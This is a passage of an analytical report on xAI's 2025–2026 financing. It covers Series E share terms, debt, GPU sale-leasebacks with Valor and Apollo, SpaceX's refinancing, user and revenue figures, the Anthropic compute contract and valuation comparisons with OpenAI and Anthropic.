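- **Dividends.** Holders were entitled to $3.77 a share each year, 5% of the price, ahead of any dividend on common stock. But the board could choose not to declare one, unpaid dividends did not build up, and xAI never declared any.
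- **Votes.** A Series E share had one vote and a Series A share had ten. Someone who paid $75.46 got a tenth of the votes of someone who had paid $1.
- **Later sales at a lower price.** In certain cases, holders could convert into more common shares if xAI went on to sell stock more cheaply.
- **Conversion.** Besides a qualifying public offering, the written consent of enough preferred holders could force all of them to convert to common stock.

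SpaceX does not rank any of xAI's series ahead of the others, although it ranks most later investors in its own preferred stock ahead of earlier ones. Such seniority was one of the rights that inflated headline valuations in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample, so its apparent absence at xAI suggests a smaller gap between the headline valuation and the fair value. The protection in a sale still made a Series E share worth more than a common share.

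During 2025 an existing shareholder sold 11.8 million xAI common shares for $600 million, or about $51 each, a third below the Series E price. The sale hints that common stock was worth less than Series E shares, but it can't establish a discount because SpaceX does not give the month. The gap would be striking if the sale took place in December, but in the summer $51 would have been well above the Series D price.

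### How the press reports and denials hold up

In January 2024, Musk dismissed as fake news a Bloomberg report that xAI had secured $500 million of a planned $1 billion. His denial looks better now, because the accounts show that xAI had sold $750 million of Series A shares to investors other than X by the end of 2023. Bloomberg's figure was therefore out of date, if it was ever right. The accounts don't show whether investors were also discussing a valuation of $15 billion to $20 billion, as Bloomberg reported, but four months after his denial Musk announced a round at $18 billion pre-money.

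The share records conflict more seriously with the reports of September 2025. CNBC reported a $10 billion raise at a $200 billion valuation, and Bloomberg wrote that xAI had raised the money. New shares would have cost roughly $62 each at that valuation, but xAI sold no series at about that price, going from $36.56 a share in one series to $75.46 in the next.

The $10 billion could not have gone into common stock either, because SpaceX, xAI and X together raised $18.8 billion from issuing shares in 2025, and the Series D and E account for $17.9 billion of that. Nearly all of the remaining $0.9 billion arrived before April, and it may well be the money that X reportedly raised in March.

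Most likely, investors discussed or even agreed terms at $200 billion in September, and xAI then raised the price before taking their money. This fits with the Qatar Investment Authority appearing on both Bloomberg's list of investors in September and xAI's in January. Musk was therefore entitled to deny that xAI had closed a round at $200 billion. His other statement, that xAI was not raising any capital "right now", is harder to believe, given the Nvidia chief executive's interview in October. Share records can't settle whether it was true, because they don't show when talks took place.

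The same records help explain Musk's one-word answer in November. OODA Loop's *Musk’s xAI raises $15 billion in latest funding round* cites a CNBC report that xAI had already raised the $15 billion, partly at a $200 billion valuation. Both details were wrong. xAI had sold only $13.5 billion of Series E shares by the end of December, so it can't have completed a $15 billion Series E in mid-November, and no investor bought shares at the $200 billion valuation.

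Musk's "False" was defensible if he meant that the details were wrong. But a reader who took it to mean that xAI was not raising $15 billion would have been misled, because investors had paid in most of that sum within seven weeks.

CNBC's next report, on 25 November, was much more accurate. The share records support the $230 billion pre-money valuation that Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, attributed to it. They also support the Wall Street Journal's description of the $15 billion as "fresh equity", which Reuters and The American Bazaar repeated. CNBC's closing date of 19 December was too early for part of the round, since xAI was still selling preferred shares in January.

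Musk had a personal interest in the change from $200 billion to $230 billion. In November 2025 he received a pay award with twelve steps tied to xAI's valuation, the first at $213 billion, $100 billion above the merger valuation. Each step would give him shares worth 1% of the company's valuation at that step, or about $2.1 billion for the first. To reach a step, xAI also had to raise at least $2 billion from investors, and Musk had to stay for a required period.

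The Series E's $230 billion valuation cleared the award's first step, which a $200 billion valuation would have missed. That may be a coincidence, as whoever designed the award may have added a round number to the last valuation. SpaceX cancelled the award in March 2026 and replaced it with a different one. The award is still a reason to want investors other than Musk's companies to buy into the round, and such investors bought $19.4 billion of the Series E.

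xAI's own announcement holds up fairly well. The round was bigger than its $15 billion target, and the excess went into shares. The October report of a $20 billion financing, which counted debt and a vehicle for buying chips, must have described a different mix of money that happened to have the same total. "Completed" was generous, though. At the end of December xAI had issued $13.5 billion of Series E shares. If Humain invested after 6 January, xAI had sold at most $16.4 billion of them on the day it announced $20 billion, and the rest could only have been commitments.

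## Borrowing and equipment leases alongside the Series E

While xAI was selling its Series E shares, it was also borrowing heavily, partly from the same firms, so reporters described the two as a single round of equity and debt. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the companies that now make up SpaceX had $22.0 billion of debt at the end of 2025, nearly all of it owed by X and xAI.

| Debt on 31 December 2025 | Amount | Interest rate |
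|---|---|---|
| X's loan from 2022 | $6.5 billion | Floating, 12.4% with fees |
| X's loan from February and April 2025 | $6.0 billion | 9.5% |
| xAI's notes from June 2025 | $3.0 billion | 12.5% |
| xAI's fixed-rate loan from June 2025 | $1.0 billion | 12.5% |
| xAI's floating-rate loan from June 2025 | $1.0 billion | Floating, 12.5% with fees |
| Sale-leaseback of November 2025 | $4.5 billion | Not given |
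| Everything else | $0.1 billion | Various |

More than half of this money was X's $12.5 billion, which Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan* traces to Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk subtracted roughly that much debt when he valued X at $33 billion in the merger. The $5 billion borrowed in June 2025 was xAI's own debt. It cost a little over $600 million a year in interest and was due in June 2030.

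Somebody buying all of xAI's shares for $230 billion would have taken on these debts as well.

### What lenders thought of the risk

Lenders earn nothing extra if a company does very well, so they set the interest rate mostly by how likely they think the company is to do badly.

SpaceX used a risk-free interest rate of about 4% when it valued staff options in 2025, so xAI was paying about 8.5 percentage points more than a borrower who was certain to repay. Suppose a lender puts $100 into xAI's notes for a year and expects to recover $50 if xAI defaults. The lender would earn as much on average as from a safe loan paying $4 if the chance of default were 13.6%. The lenders' real estimate was surely lower, because they also wanted to be paid for taking a risk. Half that risk each year would still add up to a 30% chance of default over five years.

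The 12.5% rate doesn't show that Musk's $113 billion valuation of the merged company was wrong, but it does show that lenders put little trust in it as protection against losses. The $5 billion was less than 5% of that valuation. A homeowner who borrowed 5% of the value of a house would get a low rate, because the bank could sell the house. Most of xAI's value, however, lay in profits that investors hoped it would make one day, and those hopes would probably have collapsed just when lenders needed the money.

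Lenders also saw xAI as a greater risk than the social network X. X borrowed at a fixed 9.5% in February and April 2025, three percentage points less than xAI paid in June.

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, calls the 12.5% interest rate "distressed-borrower pricing", which seems a little strong. xAI sold the notes at face value, and SpaceX estimated that they were worth 106% of it by December, which implies a yield of about 11%. Lenders had apparently become somewhat less worried, while shareholders had become far more enthusiastic, since the Series E price was double the Series D price.

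### How the chip leases work

The last big item, the sale-leaseback, is a way of getting chips without paying for them up front. xAI entered into one in late 2025 and another in January 2026. The terms of the January deal are easier to follow, because Apollo, the American investment firm that arranged the lending, has published many of them. Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026) and Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary of the notes, describe these steps:

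1. Valor Equity Partners set up a special-purpose vehicle. Investors led by Valor put in $1.9 billion, and lenders led by Apollo put in $3.5 billion at 7.375% interest.
2. The vehicle spent the $5.4 billion on Nvidia chips and other computing equipment, which it bought directly from the manufacturer.
3. It leased the equipment for five years to an xAI subsidiary called CTC. The lease is "triple net", which normally means that the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance on top of the rent.
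4. The vehicle pays its lenders out of the rent, and its shareholders receive what is left each quarter.
5. If CTC cannot pay, SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries must. SpaceX added its guarantee after it bought xAI.

This must be the Valor lease that SpaceX dates to January 2026, although Apollo does not say which lease it was. SpaceX recorded $5.365 billion of debt for the lease and amended the lease on 18 February, exactly five years before Apollo's notes fall due.

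CTC will pay $6.633 billion over the life of the lease, $1.27 billion more than the price of the equipment. If CTC pays in equal monthly instalments, the difference is equivalent to interest of about 8.7% a year. The rate is higher if larger instalments come first.

This is why the accounts show a loan. In a true sale-leaseback, the buyer takes control of the equipment and the seller rents it back. Here the lessee will use the chips for years and pay their full price with interest, much as if it had borrowed the money to buy them. Accountants call this a "failed" sale-leaseback. The chips stay among the lessee's assets, and the money that paid for them counts as its debt.

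The word "sale" is confusing because the vehicle bought the chips from the manufacturer, not from xAI. Accounting rules can treat a lessee as the seller if it controlled the equipment before the lease began, for instance because it had already ordered the equipment. xAI probably counted as the seller for this reason.

Roytburg suggests that xAI and SpaceX had designed the leases to keep the debt off the balance sheet and that PwC, the auditor, refused to allow it. The prospectus does not mention a dispute, and "failed" is a technical accounting term. The motive is also less obvious than it sounds, because American rules now put most long leases on the balance sheet anyway, so an ordinary lease would have changed the obligation's label more than its size.

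### Valor as landlord, shareholder and director

xAI's subsidiary has signed three of these leases with Valor, which together commit it to payments of about $20.2 billion.

| Lease signed | Payments over its life | Debt first recorded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, amended in November | $6.99 billion | About $5.3 billion (estimate) |
| January 2026, amended in February | $6.63 billion | $5.37 billion |
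| April 2026 | $6.59 billion | Not yet in the accounts |

The estimate for the October lease starts with the $4.5 billion still owed in December and adds the $885 million that xAI's subsidiaries paid Valor in 2025, minus $66 million of interest. On that basis, the October lease costs $1.7 billion more than the equipment, compared with $1.3 billion for the January lease. SpaceX's guarantee may partly explain January's lower figure. Apollo says the guarantee helped support an investment-grade rating, which agencies give to borrowers they consider fairly safe.

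Valor had received $2.8 billion in lease payments by the end of April 2026. It had also bought Series E shares. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and his Valor entities held 7.3% of SpaceX's Class A shares at the beginning of May.

Two specialists whom Roytburg interviewed criticized this arrangement. Nell Minow, who chairs the governance firm ValueEdge Advisors, called the leases "deeply troubling". Robert Willens of Columbia Business School noted that SpaceX says its dealings with Tesla are on terms no less favourable than an unrelated company would get, but gives no such assurance about Valor. He argued that if the rent is too high, it could amount to a "disguised dividend" for a powerful insider. SpaceX also doesn't disclose whether Gracias stayed out of the board's decisions on the leases.

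The missing sentence is weaker evidence than Willens suggests. SpaceX gives the assurance for its own agreements with Tesla but omits it from the next paragraph, which covers xAI's agreements with Tesla. SpaceX may have been unwilling to vouch for deals that xAI made before the takeover.

The interest rate on the debt provides a partial check on the rent. Apollo's lenders, who put up nearly two thirds of the money, accepted 7.375%. If the lease as a whole yields 8.7%, Valor's side would earn roughly 11% a year before fees, plus any benefit from owning the chips. That is a reasonable return on the riskier part of a chip lease. But the calculation assumes equal monthly payments, and SpaceX has not published the payment schedule.

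xAI could probably have got the financing without SpaceX's guarantee, though at a higher cost. Roytburg also reads the guarantee as a sign that xAI could not have borrowed on its own credit, but the timing counts against this. xAI completed the first transaction in November 2025, when only its own group backed the rent, and Apollo announced its $3.5 billion four weeks before SpaceX bought xAI.

Valor could profit from xAI through equipment leases as well as shares. An investor who expects to earn well from leasing equipment to a company has a reason to help its share sale succeed, even at a price that looks a little high. Nobody has shown that Valor bought shares for this reason, but its Series E purchase is weaker evidence of what the shares were worth than a purchase by an investor with no other business with xAI.

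### The vehicle reported in October 2025

The leases also explain the puzzling reports of the previous autumn. The $20 billion financing that Bloomberg reported on 8 October 2025 involved a vehicle meant to supply Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre in Memphis. Verdict reported an estimated $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt, with a five-year lease, and named Valor Capital as leader of the equity raise and Apollo among the participants. A week later *Musk’s xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), an Investing.com article based on a report by The Information, reported that Valor Equity Partners was creating the vehicle and that the arrangement was lease-to-own.

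CTC signed its first lease with Valor on 12 October, four days after Bloomberg reported on the transaction. Bloomberg got most of the structure right. It reported that equity would supply 37.5% of the money, and equity supplied 35% in the January deal.

The vehicle did not raise the reported $20 billion at once. If the April lease resembles the January one, the three leases together financed about $16 billion of equipment over half a year. The $20.2 billion of lease payments is close to the reported figure, but it includes interest, so the two are not comparable.

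Verdict also wrote that the chips, not xAI's broader assets, would secure the debt, which would have left lenders with little claim on xAI if it stopped paying. But xAI's main company, X.AI Corp., guaranteed some of CTC's obligations under the October lease, and SpaceX later guaranteed all three leases. Although a vehicle may own the chips, xAI kept the risk of being unable to pay for them, and that risk then passed to SpaceX's shareholders.

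Valor's vehicles paid for the chips with money raised in addition to the Series E. Bloomberg's sources presented the vehicle they described as part of xAI's funding round, understandably, since Valor and Nvidia were contributing to both.

### Nvidia's money and Nvidia's chips

Nvidia invested in both the Series E and Valor's fund. Apollo called it an "anchor Limited Partner" in the fund, meaning a major investor with no part in running it. The fund then bought Nvidia's chips, so some of the money Nvidia put in came back to it as revenue.

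Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers or invest in them. Investors worry when this financing becomes large, because sales then no longer reflect how much customers would buy with their own money. If a customer fails, the supplier can lose both its investment and its future sales. Fortune (2025) reported growing unease about such "circular" deals after Nvidia announced it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI.

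Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, applied this criticism to xAI's leases in May 2026. Value the Markets' *Michael Burry Raises Concerns Over GPU-Backed Securities and Financial Structures* reports that the $5.4 billion deal covered more than 100,000 chips and that Burry called its structure deceptive. The article states that Nvidia put in $1.9 billion, which would be 35% of the money for its own sale.

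The true share was probably smaller, because the $1.9 billion was the vehicle's total equity and, according to Apollo, many of Valor's institutional investors took part alongside Nvidia. The $2 billion Bloomberg reported was an upper limit, and nobody has published the amount Nvidia paid.

Nvidia had already answered the general charge in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It argued that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that AI start-ups raised most of their capital from others, The American Bazaar reported. According to TechSpot, it also denied using special-purpose vehicles to hide debt, as the energy company Enron had done. Burry replied that he was comparing Nvidia to Cisco, not Enron. Cisco sold network equipment during the late-1990s internet boom, and its sales fell when its customers ran out of money. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular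 Financing' Schemes* reports that Jim Chanos, another investor known for betting against companies, was not persuaded either.

Nvidia has the stronger case in the argument about hidden debt at xAI. The vehicle's borrowing eventually appeared in SpaceX's public accounts, although outsiders could not see it while xAI was private. Nvidia is also right that others supplied most of the money, since Apollo's lenders alone provided 65% of the January deal.

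Burry's comparison with Cisco is harder to dismiss, because it depends on whether AI companies will earn enough to keep buying chips, not on anyone hiding anything. The memo's defence of older chips is only indirectly relevant to this. Nvidia wrote that chips it released in 2020 were still busy and valuable, which would reassure a lender who had to take back xAI's equipment after three years. The lender would be less reassured if xAI had failed because demand for computing had collapsed, since the chips would then be hard to rent to anyone else.

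Suppliers have since taken on more risk in other companies' deals. Capacity describes a $35 billion vehicle for xAI's rival Anthropic in which the chip company Broadcom covers shortfalls for holders of the senior notes. Nvidia was in talks to guarantee up to $250 billion of lease payments for an OpenAI project, according to July 2026 press reports cited by peinsights in *Apollo, Blackstone, Brookfield, and KKR line up behind NVIDIA in $500bn move*. The tenant's own corporate group guarantees xAI's leases, so there is no sign that Nvidia could lose more than it invested.

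Nvidia's involvement probably did not inflate the Series E price by much. Even if Nvidia had spent the full $2 billion on Series E shares and none on the vehicle, it would have bought about a tenth of the round. Investors such as Fidelity and Baron, which do not sell chips, paid the same $75.46 a share.

### The refinancing of March 2026

A month after SpaceX took over xAI, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley was telling lenders to X and xAI to expect full repayment. The bank had not told them where the money would come from. It came from a new loan to SpaceX rather than from xAI's Series E. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) reported the loan in April.

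SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company arranges longer-term financing. It used $18.9 billion to pay off X's two big loans and everything xAI had borrowed in June 2025. The $18.9 billion included $1.16 billion in penalties for repaying early. Of those penalties, $518 million was for xAI's 12.5% notes, equal to 17% of the amount borrowed through them.

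SpaceX had good reasons to pay the penalties. The bridge loan's effective rate was 4.58%, or about $916 million a year. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* puts the saving at roughly half the previous interest bill, so SpaceX would recover the penalties in about fifteen months. Taking on so much of the old debt through subsidiaries had also put SpaceX in technical default on its own credit line, even though it had borrowed nothing from it. Its banks waived the default on the day it began the refinancing.

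The drop from 12.5% to 4.58% is weak evidence about xAI because the banks were now lending to SpaceX, whose satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. The loan was also for only eighteen months unless SpaceX extended it. The banks may have charged a lower rate in the hope of earning fees when SpaceX went public.

The bonds that replaced the bridge loan in June are a fairer comparison. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) reported the planned borrowing, and Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* reports that SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds at 5.35% to 6.65%. xAI had paid about twice those rates a year earlier, when it had to borrow on its own credit. The refinancing did not include Valor's leases. SpaceX owed $9.0 billion on the two leases in its accounts at the end of March.

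## Users, revenue and losses behind the valuation

Lenders cared mostly about whether xAI could repay them, while investors who paid $75.46 a share needed the company to grow. In its January announcement, xAI claimed "approximately 600 million monthly active users across the X and Grok apps", the main commercial figure it gave. It didn't define an active user or give separate figures for the two apps.

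X had long used the same number for itself. In its coverage of SpaceX's prospectus, Social Media Today wrote that X had repeatedly claimed 600 million monthly users over the past two years, which include the March 2025 merger. X was still reporting 600 million in February 2026, according to Sacra. The combined figure for X and Grok could match X's own only if almost everyone who used Grok was already on X. It seems more likely that xAI was repeating an old round number. The Decoder cautioned in January that far fewer people were probably using Grok itself.

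### What SpaceX counted

The prospectus gives lower figures, for two dates.

| | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users of X and Grok | 520 million | 550 million |
| Of these, used Grok's AI features | 89 million (17%) | 117 million (21%) |
| Paying subscribers | 4.9 million (0.9%) | 6.3 million (1.1%) |
| On X plans | 4.1 million | 4.4 million |
| On Grok plans | 0.9 million | 1.9 million |

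The December column is the fairer test of the January claim, because it dates from a week earlier. xAI's 600 million was 15% higher.

SpaceX counts people as monthly active users if they have a registered X or Grok account and used either service at least once in 30 days, through a browser or a mobile app. The 117 million therefore includes account holders who asked Grok only one question in March.

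Some people use both X and Grok, so adding the two services' user counts overstates the total. If 100 people use X, 30 use Grok and 20 of them use both, the counts add up to 130, but there are only 110 users. SpaceX uses sign-in records to identify people who use both and tries to count them once.

xAI's claim of 600 million users probably has the same explanation as X's older claim of 600 million for itself. X may have included visitors without an account, whom SpaceX leaves out, or it may have rounded up generously. Double counting could also explain xAI's claim, because adding Grok's 89 million users to X's would give 600 million if about 80 million of Grok's users also used X. That much overlap is plausible because Grok is built into X. But double counting can't explain X's claim, since X can't have had more users than X and Grok combined.

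Social Media Today attributed all 550 million users to X alone. X's total could be from 433 million, if no Grok user also used X, to 550 million, if all of them did. In one passage, SpaceX called all 550 million "monthly active AI users", although nearly four in five had not used Grok's AI features.

SpaceX also reported 1.3 billion "supported accounts" active over twelve months. It counts accounts rather than people, and warns that the total may include bots and spam accounts. Its definition of monthly active users doesn't mention bots.

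Activity on X may have fallen as well. Social Media Today compared the 350 million posts a day in SpaceX's prospectus with the 500 million that X reported in 2023. The 350 million even includes interactions with Grok, though the two figures may differ in other ways.

The user counts appear in SpaceX's description of its business in the prospectus, outside the financial statements that its auditor examined, and SpaceX asks readers to treat them as an estimate. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, wrongly called them "SEC-audited". The SEC, the US securities regulator, doesn't audit companies, and SpaceX warns on the cover of the prospectus that the regulator has not vouched for the document's accuracy. The counts are still better evidence than xAI's January post, because they come with a definition and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

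### How many users paid

In March 2026, about one user in five used Grok and about one in ninety paid for a subscription. Of the 6.3 million subscribers, 4.4 million were paying for X's premium plans, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed all of them to Grok. The premium plans include access to Grok's models, which may be why some people bought them.

Grok's own subscriptions more than doubled in three months. Some of that growth may have come from a basic plan, SuperGrok Lite, which SpaceX includes in its March count but doesn't list for December. The prospectus doesn't show how many people chose it.

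theinnovationattorney, a newsletter, contrasts the 1.1% of users who pay with 45% at the music service Spotify. The comparison is a bit unfair to X, which is mainly an advertising business and earns money from people who never subscribe. A narrower calculation compares the 1.9 million subscribers on Grok plans with the 117 million people who used Grok, which gives 1.6%. That is still a small base of paying customers for a company valued at $230 billion.

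### Where the revenue came from

SpaceX reports xAI's results as part of its AI segment, which also includes X. The segment's revenue was $3.2 billion in 2025, 22% more than in 2024 but only 8% more than in 2023. This revenue came from advertising on X, subscriptions to X and Grok, and licences that let other companies use X's data. The segment also charges software developers for access to Grok's models.

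SpaceX wrote that X had generated substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024, so the segment's growth in 2025 gives a rough upper limit on Grok's revenue that year. Revenue grew by $581 million, including $365 million from X and Grok subscriptions, $116 million from advertising and $88 million from data licences. The remaining $12 million or so came from everything else, including developers' fees. Even if Grok accounted for all the growth in subscriptions and all of that remainder, it earned less than $400 million, or about 12% of the segment's revenue. The true figure could be higher only if X's own subscription revenue shrank or Grok had already earned a little in 2024.

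Sacra's estimate is consistent with that ceiling. It put xAI's annualized revenue at about $500 million at the end of 2025, excluding X's advertising. An annualized figure projects the latest month or quarter over a year, so it can exceed the year's actual revenue when revenue is growing. Sacra probably excluded X's subscriptions too, since it put those alone at $1 billion a year in February.

Chowdhry's news article on the filing, *SpaceX*, reported the $365 million as the total revenue from X and Grok subscriptions in 2025, but it was only the increase from 2024.

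Advertising has been the weaker part of the business. Ad revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 as advertisers left X, and recovered only a fifth of that in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $100 million lower than a year earlier, which SpaceX blamed on a rebuild of its advertising system. The whole segment's revenue that quarter was $818 million, about a third less than Twitter alone had once made in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

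Investors valued xAI at $230 billion, about 72 times the segment's 2025 revenue, and most of that revenue still came from a social network.

### Where the money went

The AI segment's operating loss in 2025 was $6.4 billion. It spent almost $3 for every dollar of revenue.

| Cost in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research and development | $5.1 billion |
| Running the services | $2.2 billion |
| Sales, administration and legal costs | $1.8 billion |
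| Restructuring | $0.5 billion |

X and Grok earned more than they cost to run, so the loss came mainly from developing new models. Research and development expenses were only $186 million in 2023. They rose by $3.9 billion in 2025, with about four fifths of the increase going to computing, including rented cloud capacity and depreciation of xAI's own chips, and the rest to staff. The restructuring cost was mostly for settlements with former Twitter employees and had little to do with AI.

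The segment also spent $12.7 billion on capital expenditures, mostly data centres and their equipment. This spending is deducted from profit over several years. For example, a company that buys a chip for $50,000 and expects to use it for five years might record a cost of $10,000 a year. The operating loss already includes such yearly costs, so adding it to capital spending would count some equipment twice.

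SpaceX's adjusted loss for the segment, which excludes depreciation, share-based pay, restructuring and write-downs, was $1.2 billion in 2025. Adding the $12.7 billion of capital spending gives about $14 billion, or $1.2 billion a month, before interest, which is a better estimate of the cash xAI needed. Bloomberg's June 2025 report that xAI was burning through $1 billion a month was about right.

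At that pace, the $19.4 billion recorded from the Series E would have lasted nearly seventeen months. But the segment spent more than twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026, and at the new rate the money would have lasted only seven months. Loans and chip leases could make it last longer.

### The first three quarters of 2026

The segment's revenue then rose very quickly, after years of hardly growing.

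| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion loss | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | $1.6 billion loss | $5.6 billion |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion loss | $7.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion loss | $15.8 billion |
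| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | Probably a profit | Up to $19.6 billion |

(The 2023 loss includes $3.8 billion for writing down the Twitter brand when Musk renamed the network X.)

Most of the new revenue came from renting out computing capacity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that these agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. Without them, the segment's revenue would have been a little under $1 billion, not much more than in the first quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that a single "Customer B", apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter. That is about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the rental income.

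The AI segment's capital spending doubled from the first quarter to the second. It reached $15.8 billion that quarter, more than in all of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Patra and Kapadia (2026) reported in *SpaceX postQ* that AI capital spending was 47.5% above analysts' forecasts and that management expected cloud services to lead near-term growth.

*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion for the AI segment, which SpaceX had by then renamed "Super Intelligence". SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which satellite internet contributed $2.37 billion, leaving $420 million for the AI and rocket businesses combined. The rocket business had lost more than $500 million in each of the two previous quarters. Unless it swung to a profit of more than $420 million, the AI segment made an operating profit.

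The third-quarter results are weaker evidence of Grok's performance than the headline suggests. Anthropic's rent at the full rate would be $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's revenue. Gerut also credits Google, which rents capacity too, and the acquisition of Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. Her report doesn't show how much of the revenue came from Grok or X.

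Investors who bought Series E shares in January can't have relied on these results in any detail. SpaceX signed the Anthropic contract four months later, and the segment spent more on equipment in the first half of 2026 than in the previous three years combined.

### The contract with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes directly with xAI. In May 2026 it agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus and Colossus II, along with storage and networking. According to SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. It paid less in May and June 2026, while SpaceX was still making the capacity available.

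The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, almost five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. Anthropic would pay about $45 billion over the life of the contract. But after the first three months either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time. SiliconANGLE puts the amount contracted under SpaceX's cloud agreements at $14.1 billion, which suggests that SpaceX does not count the whole $45 billion as secure.

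Anthropic's rent works out at about $3,850 per chip per month, about three and a half times what xAI pays under its own lease from January 2026. That lease costs $6.63 billion over five years and reportedly covers more than 100,000 chips, which is at most about $1,100 per chip per month. Anthropic's rent also covers buildings, electricity and upkeep, and the chips may be different models, but there seems to be room for a good profit.

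Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that the infrastructure would pay for itself in 2.2 months, even at double the cost SpaceX had disclosed. The chips would probably take much longer. Anthropic's rent over 2.2 months is $2.75 billion, or about $8,500 per chip, whereas the January lease financed up to $54,000 of equipment per chip. At that price, 325,000 chips would cost about $17.6 billion and take 14 months of rent to pay off, before electricity and other running costs. That would still be well within the five years for which xAI leases the equipment.

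### Valuable data centres or spare capacity?

The contract can be read as evidence that xAI's computing infrastructure is valuable whether or not people like Grok. Morningstar calls it a "standalone commercial asset". Anthropic has its own successful models and had no reason to rent from a competitor except that it needed the chips. If Grok failed, SpaceX could still rent the data centres to other AI companies, as long as demand for computing held up.

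xAI may instead have been renting out capacity its own products didn't need. Morningstar's article also supports this reading, describing the deal as a way of making money from "dormant capacity". Grok had fewer than two million subscribers on its own plans, and the American government hardly used it. Gizmodo cites a Reuters count of more than 400 government uses of AI in 2025 for which agencies named a supplier. Only three involved Grok or xAI, while 234 involved OpenAI.

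In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX had left this remark out of its prospectus. The group also suggested an impairment test to check whether xAI's assets are still worth the value recorded in the accounts.

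Such a test might not have changed much, because the chips could evidently earn rent well above their cost. xAI had also already expensed most of what it spent developing Grok, so little of that remained to be written down.

SpaceX reports that its installed chips could draw 1.0 gigawatt of power in March 2026, but theinnovationattorney notes that it doesn't disclose how much of that capacity was in use. A shortage of users wouldn't necessarily leave chips idle, because developers can use almost any number of them to train models. SpaceX wrote that it had enough capacity for both Anthropic and its own work, and that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

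By signing the contract, SpaceX chose $1.25 billion a month over giving its own researchers another 325,000 chips. That is somewhat discouraging for investors who bought xAI shares because they expected Grok to overtake its rivals. A company that thought extra computing would soon put its own model ahead would have been reluctant to rent so much of it to a competitor. However, SpaceX may simply have wanted the income before it went public, and it could take the chips back with 90 days' notice.

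The first reading is therefore right about the hardware, but the hardware explains only part of the $230 billion valuation. The AI segment's capital spending from 2023 to 2025 was $18.8 billion, about 8% of the valuation. That total may leave out the roughly $5 billion of chips that xAI leased in October 2025, and adding them would raise the share to about 10%. The full $45 billion from Anthropic would equal about a fifth of the valuation, even if supplying the computing cost nothing. Investors in January must have been paying mainly for X, for what they hoped Grok would become, and for data centres that xAI had yet to build.

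## How the valuation compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic

For investors in AI companies, the closest alternatives to xAI in January 2026 were Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both were private and losing money, and both had sold shares in the previous few months, so their valuations give some idea of whether $230 billion was reasonable for xAI.

### Second place or third

OpenAI's most recent valuation came from a resale of existing shares. Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, according to one person familiar with the deal cited in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025). OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion.

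Those figures put xAI second. The New York Times probably used them in its article on the Series E, because it wrote that the three companies were together worth "nearly $1 trillion", and $500 billion, $230 billion and $183 billion add up to $913 billion.

But Anthropic's valuation had changed by then. On 18 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion, but did not give a valuation. RTTNews' *Microsoft And Nvidia Deals Push Anthropic Toward A $350 Bln Valuation* cited a source close to the deal for a valuation in the range of $350 billion, and cautioned that the round was not final. Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI ‘circularity’ concerns* (2025) reported the $350 billion figure without that caveat. In January The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic was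 raising another $10 billion at the same valuation, in a round led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue.

The final deal confirmed this. Anthropic raised $30 billion, three times the reported amount, at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so its pre-money valuation was $350 billion.

| Company | When investors set the price | Pre-money | Post-money |
|---|---|---|---|
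| OpenAI | October 2025, resale | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $170 billion | $183 billion |
| Anthropic | Reported November 2025, completed early 2026 | $350 billion | $380 billion |
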